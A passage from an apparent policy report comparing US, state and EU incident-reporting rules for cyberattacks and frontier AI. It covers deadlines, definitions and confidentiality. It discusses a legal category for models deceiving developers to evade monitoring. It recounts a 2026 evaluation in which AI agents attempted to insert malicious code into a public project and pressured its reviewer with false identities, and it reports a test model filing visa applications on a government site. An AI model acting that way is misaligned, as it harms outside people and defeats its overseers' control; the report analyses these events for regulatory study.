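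Industry groups hope for such cuts. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance expected CISA to settle on "a few of the most important pieces of information" in each report. Another industry source told CyberScoop that conversations with CISA pointed to a smaller, simpler rule that the agency could build on later. These people are lobbying for that result, and CISA did not commit to it at the town halls. Caleb Skeath, one of the Covington lawyers who analyzed the meetings, had said in 2025 that the administration could change only so much without going back to Congress. Until the text is public, nobody outside the government can tell whether the extra year produced a better rule.

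CISA did not need to wait so long. It could have held the town halls in 2025, as soon as it decided to reconsider the proposal. It could also have issued a narrow rule by the deadline, perhaps covering only the organizations that everyone agreed were critical, and added others later. The Act expressly allows CISA to amend the final rule, although each amendment must go through public comment. In its report on the 2027 Homeland Security spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee urges CISA to finish the rule promptly.

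### Two faster routes

The SEC proposed its disclosure rule for listed companies in March 2022, the same month Biden signed CIRCIA, and adopted it about 16 months later. CISA took almost 30 months just to get its CIRCIA rule from proposal to White House review.

The SEC had an easier task than CISA. It had legal authority over listed companies, which already filed public reports with it, so it did not have to decide which organizations belonged to 16 different sectors. "Material" also had an established meaning in securities law. As an independent commission, the SEC did not need to send its rule to the White House for review. It was also fast partly because it did not have to harmonize its rule with other agencies' requirements, as Congress had asked CISA to attempt.

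The Coast Guard's rule had a similar advantage. It applies only to vessels and facilities that already needed federally approved security plans, and the Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's proposed definition of an incident. The rule also phases in its requirements. Operators had to start reporting in July 2025 but have until July 2027 to submit full cybersecurity plans. CISA could likewise start with reports from some sectors and add the rest later, since the Act lets it set more than one effective date.

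California's AI law, by contrast, defines a critical safety incident and sets the reporting deadline in the statute itself. Developers therefore knew what they would have to report, and how quickly, when the governor signed it in September 2025, about three months before it took effect in January 2026. CIRCIA also set reporting deadlines, but more than four years later companies still do not know exactly which incidents will trigger them.

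The three months don't include the time California's legislators spent agreeing on a definition. CISA had to work out its definitions after CIRCIA became law. California's task was also much smaller, because only a few companies train frontier models. Congress would have struggled to write thresholds for hospitals, dams and school districts into a bill, and a dispute over any one could have held up the rest.

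Definitions in a statute are also harder to correct. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may fall behind new threats and that one definition may be too broad for some industries and too narrow for others. CIRCIA's fixed 72-hour deadline already causes a similar problem, because CISA cannot shorten it to match other agencies' rules. But the Research Service notes that Congress may have to write more specific statutes anyway after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

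Congress could have combined the two methods. The Act already spells out the duty to report ransom payments, so Congress could have applied it immediately to an easily identified group, such as federally insured banks, and left CISA to extend it to others by regulation. Those banks would have had one more report to file before CISA could sign any agreements with their regulators, but CISA could have been collecting ransom payment data since 2022.

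## Incident duties for frontier AI developers in state and EU law

California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident and sets the reporting deadline in the statute itself, so developers need not wait for an agency to do either. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 later did the same. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets the deadlines.

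| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Same definition as California | Serious incident |
| Trigger | Discovering the incident | Determining that it has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
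| Clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Emergency rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | None |
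| Updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days under the code |

### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident in the same words. The three laws therefore differ in their deadlines and recipients but cover the same events:

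- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

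Deception does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

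The definition does not specify how much harm must occur when such a risk materializes. It is most naturally read to require death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a prosecutor could argue that "harm resulting from" the risk includes a smaller disaster that might have grown.

Deception of the developer is the only event on the list that requires no harm. The California bill was originally broader, but according to an Assembly analysis, an amendment limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This limit is practical because a developer can usually tell whether someone was hurt more easily than it can judge how dangerous a near miss was. It also spares the state from reports about every odd laboratory result. However, it fits poorly with the purpose stated in the bill's findings, to keep authorities "promptly informed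 of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

The effect is clearest for stolen weights. The theft in the opening example starts Illinois's 72-hour clock only if it leads to death or injury, but it would probably be reportable under CIRCIA even if it led to nothing else.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines incidents more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. Losing exclusive control of the weights might be enough, because they are valuable. But the definition only helps identify the employees the chapter protects, who are those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It does not extend the developer's duty to report.

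### Deadlines and recipients in the states

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. New York set a 72-hour deadline, though an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, aligned its definitions with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law. Illinois also chose 72 hours, in a statute that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

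The 72-hour clocks in Illinois and New York start slightly differently. Suppose a developer has strong evidence of an incident on Monday at 9:00 but reaches a formal determination only on Thursday at 9:00. In Illinois the report is due on Thursday at 9:00, because the clock starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York's text lists the same trigger "or" a determination, so a developer might argue that it could wait until Sunday. That reading would make the first trigger almost pointless, so a cautious lawyer would advise filing by Thursday at 9:00 in both states.

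New York's reports will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which would also receive the New York bank's ransomware notices. Illinois requires reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. The agency must consult the attorney general when designing the reporting mechanism, so one form may serve both.

All three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This duty covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves had copied a model's weights and were about to use them in an attack, the developer would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone until the theft had injured someone.

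Under the emergency rule, the developer must make the disclosure "as required by law", which could create a new duty or only refer to duties in other laws. It is also unclear whether a call to the police replaces the ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule, which might suggest that it does, but Illinois has no such phrase. Making both reports is safer, since the police and the state AI office are likely to need different information.

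The reports can be very short, whereas CISA's proposed rule would require far more information. California's form collects the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's form must collect the same information. A developer that learns more may amend its report in any of the three states but does not have to.

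State officials will receive some information about dangers that have not yet caused harm. Large frontier developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Members of the public may also report incidents. Neither the summaries nor public reports would give officials reliable early notice of a theft, because the summaries follow a schedule and outsiders are unlikely to know about the theft.

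### The EU's Act and its code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which a model contributes, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims.

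The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that only suspects this must still report if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

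The code expressly counts the removal of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Its definition covers both access to weights and their transfer, whether by an outsider or by the model itself, even if no one is hurt.

The Act's list of consequences does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The Commission might answer that losing a model worth billions is serious harm to property. A company that has signed the code would take a risk by relying on the narrower reading, because it would be ignoring the five-day deadline it agreed to. A company that has not signed is bound only by the Act's general duty and has a stronger argument that this duty does not cover a theft without other harm.

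Reporting in the EU also takes more work. The first report must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. While the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must file a final report that analyzes the root cause and any related patterns, which can include data on near misses. The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

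The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 73 separately requires developers that also sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty (2025) excludes general-purpose models, so developers have little official guidance on the question of stolen weights.

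### Stolen weights and eight possible recipients

Suppose a large frontier developer is listed on a US stock exchange, offers its models in all three states and the EU, and has signed the EU code. It is late 2027, all three state laws apply, and CISA's rule is in force as proposed. On Monday at 9:00, the security team finds that an intruder has copied the weights of the company's best model. The team is certain of this from the logs, so every reporting period that runs from discovery, awareness or reasonable belief starts at once. The theft has injured nobody, and the intruder took no personal data. On Wednesday, executives conclude that the theft is material to investors.

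In a variant of this case, the thieves have already used the stolen model in an attack that injured one person, and the developer has clear evidence of this at 9:00 on Monday.

| Recipient | Nobody hurt | One person hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority | No duty | Tuesday, 9:00, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| CISA | Thursday, 9:00 | Thursday, 9:00 |
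| New York Department of Financial Services | No duty | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | No duty | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Illinois attorney general | No duty | Thursday, 9:00 |
| EU AI Office | Saturday | Saturday |
| SEC, in a public filing | Tuesday of the second week | Tuesday of the second week |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No duty | Tuesday of the third week |

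If nobody is hurt, the developer must send three notices, none of them to a state AI office. CISA is the only American agency that receives a confidential report, and it does so because the event is a cyberattack. Officials in California, New York and Illinois might first learn of the theft from the company's public SEC filing.

The developer would have to notify CISA if the proposed rule covers both the developer and the theft, which seems likely. Whether it must notify the SEC depends on whether its executives consider the theft important to investors. In December 2026, with CISA's rule still unfinished, a developer without listed shares could suffer the same theft and have no duty under any of these American laws to tell anyone.

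One injury adds four notices, or five if the danger continues. Any "bodily injury" satisfies the state definition, even a minor one. The developer would still have to establish that the theft resulted in the injury, and that question could remain in dispute for more than 72 hours. Suppose the thieves used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, then attacked the hospital, and a patient was harmed because treatment came late. The developer might argue that the attackers caused the injury and could have found the flaw without its model. The "reasonable belief" trigger in New York and Illinois reduces this problem because it does not let the developer wait for proof.

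California's 15-day period would end last, 12 days after the Illinois and New York deadlines, although several leading developers have their headquarters in California. The company could send the same text to all the state offices on Thursday, and most companies probably would. The longer period mainly helps a company that wants more time to decide whether an event qualifies, though the New York and Illinois deadlines will soon make that extra time less useful.

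The EU deadline does not change, because the theft alone starts the five-day period. If the attack had killed someone, the code would allow 10 days to report the death, though in practice a company would include the death and the theft in its Saturday report. The code sets deadlines by type of consequence, and a company may need longer to find out whether its model contributed to a death than to confirm a break-in.

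In a real theft, the developer would probably not learn of the injury on the same morning. A thief could run the copied model on private computers, where the developer has no logs. If the thief caused an injury six weeks later, the state reporting periods would start only when the developer learned of facts linking that injury to the theft, which might never happen. The states would then receive their reports long after a warning could have helped other developers check for the same intruder, or not at all.

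### The July 2026 incident in Britain

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, is a harder test because it involved no theft. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

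The reviewer refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow.

Only California's law was in force, but none of the three would have required a report. No one gained unauthorized access to the models' weights. The incident could not count as a reportable loss of control because it caused no death or injury, or as the materialization of a catastrophic risk because it caused no harm of any kind.

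Deception is the closest fit. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, since AISI designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception. But the state definition covers only deception against the developer that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and the agent's main targets were people outside the company that made it. The developers' filters were already off, by AISI's choice. The event would fall outside the definition unless an investigation found that the model had also deceived Anthropic.

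This result fits poorly with the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Here a model attempted one. The attempt may never have threatened harm on the required scale, but malicious code in widely used software can spread far, as the SolarWinds attack showed. An official trying to understand that danger would want to know about a failed attempt.

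The EU regime comes closer to covering it. The code's five-day category includes "cyberattacks", and the agents' conduct included attempts at one. But the category is for a serious cybersecurity breach, and AISI found that the most serious attempts had failed. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which describes these events well, but developers need to include near misses only when they report patterns connected with an actual serious incident. It is therefore doubtful that the developers had to report, even if a test in Britain falls within the EU's rules.

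CIRCIA would probably not have filled the gap, because CISA's proposed rule excludes unsuccessful attempts. The incident also exposed a problem that a wider definition alone would not solve, because AISI discovered the behavior but the state laws place the reporting duty on the developer. A developer whose model misbehaves in an outside laboratory can report only after the laboratory tells it, and the states do not require the laboratory to tell it. In this case AISI was open and has continued to investigate with both companies.

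AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and published its findings. AISI does not mention any filing with a regulator in its account. The AI Incident Database lists the events as *Incident 1633* (2026), but it is a public catalog, and its entries are not official reports. There is no public record of whether Anthropic or OpenAI voluntarily filed an official report.

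### What is known about reports to California

California is the only state whose reporting duty has been in force long enough to produce any results, but the number of reports it has received does not appear to be public. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

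A first summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that frontier models had injured nobody, that developers had failed to connect injuries with their models, or that the definition had excluded the events worth knowing about. The electric utilities' four years without a qualifying event are ambiguous in the same way. California allows developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and they are free to describe near misses, but a company has little reason to volunteer one.

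The events of the summer have put pressure on California to widen its AI safety law, SB 53. The law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's technology (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. In August, OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

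An executive order cannot change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because the definition is in the statute. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not include the definition of a critical safety incident in that requirement, so the annual process could change which developers must report without any review of which incidents they must report.

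New York has more room to act without new legislation. Its AI office may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could use that power to ask for reports of stolen weights or failed attacks, though a developer might argue in court that the state legislature had already decided which incidents must be reported.

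## Confidentiality, liability and enforcement for those who report

A company that reports an attack to CISA gives the government a written account of weaknesses in its defenses. Customers could use that account in a lawsuit, a regulator could use it to justify a fine, and a journalist could request a copy. CIRCIA restricts all three, but most of its protections cover only the report, not the facts in it.

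### What CIRCIA protects

The protections in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* apply to both voluntary and required reports.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | The report is exempt from federal, state, local and tribal records laws | Covers only reports submitted to CISA |
| Privilege | Reporting does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection | Gives no privilege to material that had none |
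| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report | Suits over the attack itself can go ahead |
| Evidence | Courts and regulators cannot use the report, or records created solely to prepare it | All other records stay open to discovery |
| Regulation | No government may regulate a company using information it got solely from the company's report to CISA | Does not cover information from other sources, or regulators that accept CISA reports in place of their own |

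The limit on evidence matters most in practice. Suppose customers sue the New York bank over their stolen records. In *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, they cannot obtain the bank's report to CISA or a memo that staff wrote only to prepare it. They can still demand the server logs, the emails about a security update that nobody installed and, unless some other privilege applies, the findings of the contractor who investigated the break-in. Staff usually investigate an attack to stop it, so few of their records will exist for the "sole purpose" of reporting to CISA. CISA's proposed rule would also make the bank keep much of this evidence for two years, which would help the customers' lawyers.

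The bar on lawsuits is narrower still, because it covers only suits based solely on the submission of a report. It might stop a software supplier from suing the bank for reporting that the supplier's product was the weak point. Few people hurt by an attack would need to sue on that basis.

CIRCIA limits how regulators can use information obtained "solely" through reports to CISA. New York's financial regulator receives its own notice of an attack on a bank, so it can investigate the bank regardless of what the bank tells CISA. Companies that already report to several agencies therefore gain less from this protection than a water utility with no other federal cyber reporting duty.

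The limit also does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. If New York accepted CISA's form, the bank would have one fewer report to write, but New York could use the CISA report to fine it, just as it can already use the notice the bank sends it today. Without the exception, a regulator that joined a single channel would lose information it now has for enforcement, and few would agree to join.

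If a defense contractor used CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports to report to the Pentagon instead of CISA, it would probably lose most of these protections, which cover information submitted to CISA. It would have to rely on the Pentagon's own confidentiality rules.

Federal agencies may use reports only for listed purposes. They can identify threats and security flaws, respond to a specific danger of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protect children, and investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident, along with certain other offenses. Read literally, the rule against using reports as evidence would keep a report out of the attacker's trial, so prosecutors would have to use it as a lead and prove their case with other records. Regulators may also use reports when they write cybersecurity rules. If several reports described the same unrepaired flaw,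 an agency could require every company in the industry to fix it, but it could not use those reports to penalize the companies that sent them.

### What happens to a company that does not report

Suppose a privately owned water utility suffers a reportable attack but doesn't report it, and CISA reads about the shutdown in a newspaper. Under CIRCIA's enforcement provisions, also in the U.S. Code, CISA's director can first ask the utility for information. If the utility has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce the information, but may not delegate that decision. If the utility ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court. A judge can punish continued refusal as contempt.

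The statute sets no fine for a late or missing report. But a company that doesn't report until it is subpoenaed risks losing its protection, because the director may pass the subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who can use it to prosecute or take enforcement action.

Information a company provides in response to the first request, however, has the same protection as a report. A company could therefore say nothing until CISA asks and lose little under the statute. It might reasonably expect CISA never to ask, since the agency can do so only if news coverage or the government's own information gives it reason to suspect an incident. This gives companies little incentive to report promptly, though leniency is easier to justify when the company is the victim of a crime. The director must also consider how hard it was to tell that a reportable incident had occurred,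 and whether the company knew CISA's procedures.

State, local, tribal and territorial governments are exempt from the whole enforcement process. Under the proposed rule, a county or a large school district would have to report, but CISA could not subpoena one that refused. The exemption would presumably also cover a city-owned water system, but not a private one.

CISA must tell Congress every year how many requests, subpoenas and referrals it has made. Once the final rule takes effect, those figures will be the first evidence of how firmly CISA enforces the duty to report.

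### Confidentiality and penalties in the AI laws

The state AI laws rely much more on penalties. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG, lists civil penalties in all three states, enforced by the attorney general. For New York, KPMG worked from amendments that were still pending. The EU's AI Act sets the fines for developers of general-purpose models and requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

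| Regime | Confidentiality of reports | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Exempt from federal and state records laws | No fine; contempt of court for defying a subpoena | CISA and the US Attorney General |
| California | Exempt from the state records law | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York | KPMG lists no exemption | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
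| Illinois | Exempt from the state records law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU | Officials must protect confidential information | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

A developer in New York might have to rely on general exceptions to the state's records law, such as the one for trade secrets. Illinois has the longest list of exempt documents, including incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, reports from employees, and the unredacted audits that large developers must commission starting in 2028.

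The state penalties are small for large frontier developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. By contrast, a company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. For the largest developers, bad publicity from hiding an incident may be a stronger deterrent than any state penalty.

The states have a better chance than CISA of hearing about an incident that a company hides, because California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report to the authorities. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about risk or compliance, which gives prosecutors a second ground for a case against a developer that plays down an incident.

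KPMG's comparison includes nothing like CIRCIA's limits on using reports as evidence or for regulation. A public records exemption keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but does not by itself stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding it in court or the state from using it against the developer. In Illinois, a developer must send its report directly to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Similarly, the European Commission's AI Office receives the reports and the Commission imposes the fines. In California, reports go to the state's emergency office instead, but KPMG notes that the attorney general's office may also pass incident reports on, so it can evidently obtain them.

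### When the reporter is the source of the harm

Those who report under CIRCIA are usually victims of a crime, but an AI developer may have to report what its own model did to somebody else. In October 2026, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. Anthropic was reporting its own model's misuse of a government service, not an attack on itself. The department processed none of the applications, and the model did not compromise the department's systems.

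The first argument for giving developers CIRCIA's protections is that they would report more candidly. To prevent a second incident, officials need to know why the developer's safeguards failed, but that explanation is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most want to use in court. Without protection, a developer's lawyers will probably keep the explanation as short as the law allows, and the three states' laws allow a very short one. People harmed by a model would lose fairly little under the protections. They would have to do without the developer's summary of the logs, test results and internal messages, but they could still demand the records themselves.

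Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a disagreement between two policy specialists about the legal risk of reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, said that reporting could open companies to litigation and that a proposal with this effect would be difficult to enact. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, said a well-designed system would reduce the risk. Companies have to show in court that they acted reasonably, she argued, and those that took part in monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements have "documented evidence of due diligence."

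Jeanmarie's argument fits poorly with CIRCIA's model because CIRCIA bars any use of the report in court, even by a company defending itself. The company would have to prove its diligence with other records, such as those of changes it made afterwards. Her argument also applies best to careful companies. A developer whose report describes a warning it ignored has documented its own negligence, and Thierer's concern fully applies to it. Neither offered evidence of how companies behave, and CIRCIA cannot provide any yet.

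Critics of equal treatment can point first to the limit on regulators. After a bank robbery, the state mainly wants to catch the robbers, and it can promise not to punish the bank for what the bank discloses. But when a model deceives its developer's monitoring system, the developer is the state's main concern. Illinois officials who read about such an incident would want to check whether the company had followed its published safety framework. Under CIRCIA's rule, they could not act on the report unless they had learned the same facts elsewhere, which outsiders would rarely know.

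A person hurt in an AI incident may also need the report more than a hacked bank's customer does. State breach laws require the bank to tell customers that their data was stolen, while the state AI laws require the developer to report to government offices but not to the person hurt. If an attack on a hospital delayed a patient's treatment, the patient might never learn that the attackers had used an AI model, and so would not know whose logs to ask for.

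A company hit by a cyberattack bears much of the harm itself. Colonial Pipeline, for example, shut its pipeline and paid a ransom. But when an AI model harms other people, its developer may lose very little unless somebody sues or fines it, so weakening the threat of lawsuits and fines gives it less reason to be careful.

Victims of attacks can also be at fault, so the contrast in these arguments is too sharp. Colonial had reportedly left an outdated account open to its attackers, and the attack left the public short of fuel. CIRCIA protects a bank's report even if the bank's poor security exposed its customers. Developers can also be victims, like any other company that has suffered a theft, if an intruder copies their model's weights.

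The protection could therefore depend on the incident rather than the type of company. CIRCIA's exemption from public records laws, its rule on privilege and its bar on using the report as evidence seem reasonable for both thefts of model weights and harm caused by a model, because they leave the underlying records available. The limit on regulators suits thefts much better than such harm. However, a developer may not know at first which kind of event it faces, and some events are both, such as when a thief uses a stolen model to injure someone. In either case, the company would have to decide how much to put in its report before it knew which rule applied.

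### The FTC's demands for incident records

Even strong protection within a reporting channel does not stop other agencies from using their own powers. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

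The FTC does not receive reports under any of the AI incident laws, but it did not need a new statute to issue the subpoenas because it can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive. It requested marketing materials alongside incident records, which suggests one possible theory: that the companies told customers their products were safer than their own records showed. The day the FTC issued the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

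Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. The article said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

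CIRCIA's protections would have made little difference here. If the companies had reported the same incidents to CISA, the FTC could not have built a case on those reports, but it could still have demanded the underlying logs, emails and test results, because the companies had not created those records solely for CISA. A national AI channel with the same terms would leave developers just as exposed. Only a much broader law could protect them, and it would also keep consumer protection officials from checking a company's safety claims against its records.

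The timing of the FTC's subpoenas could make developers more cautious about what they volunteer. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8. The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body on AI policy, announced that all AI companies must notify the government of such incidents and fix them (first reported in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The force named no penalties. Andrew Ferguson, one of its two chairs, also chairs the FTC, which issued its subpoenas five days after the announcement. Anthropic's disclosure did not start the FTC's investigation, which opened in the summer, and no public evidence shows that it prompted the subpoenas. But a developer's lawyer will notice that an official who helps run the new reporting mandate also leads an agency that can sue the company.

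### A protection that keeps expiring

Companies also have to consider how long a protection will last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages them to share signs of cyberattacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use, with the government and each other. This sharing is voluntary, but CIRCIA's reports will be compulsory. The act requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that followed its rules. It also gives protection from antitrust law, exempts the shared information from public records laws and limits how regulators can use it.

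Congress gave the act a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. Lawmakers revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It then lapsed for four more days, until President Trump signed a renewal through September 30, 2026 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill later extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

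The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it protected companies that had kept sharing during both gaps. But lawyers who had to decide in October 2025 whether their company should warn a competitor about an attack could not have known that Congress would restore the protection four months later.

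The dispute blocking a longer renewal is mostly about online speech, not sharing threat data. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wants any long extension to limit government pressure over social media posts. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul objects to CISA's past efforts to influence online content. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the act, which has the same initials.

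Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders need legal certainty to share warnings in time. The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

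The lapses seem to have done less damage than lawyers feared. During the first lapse, a legal update on Mondaq warned that companies might share less. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His members had set up their sharing arrangements before the act expired, so they are the companies least likely to stop. A new AI channel would begin without such arrangements, and each developer would be deciding for the first time whether to trust it.

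CIRCIA's protections have no expiry date. An expiry date is useful in one way, because it forces Congress to revisit a law. Daniel, for example, would like the 2015 act to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's answers without permission. Congress could get the same opportunity by scheduling a review and leaving the protection in force if it missed the date.

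## Proposals for a national AI incident channel

The main AI bills drafted in Congress in 2026 would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. They differ on which events a developer must report, how quickly, and whether it must still report to the states. Two House bills from the summer set out the reporting duty in detail.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
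|---|---|---|
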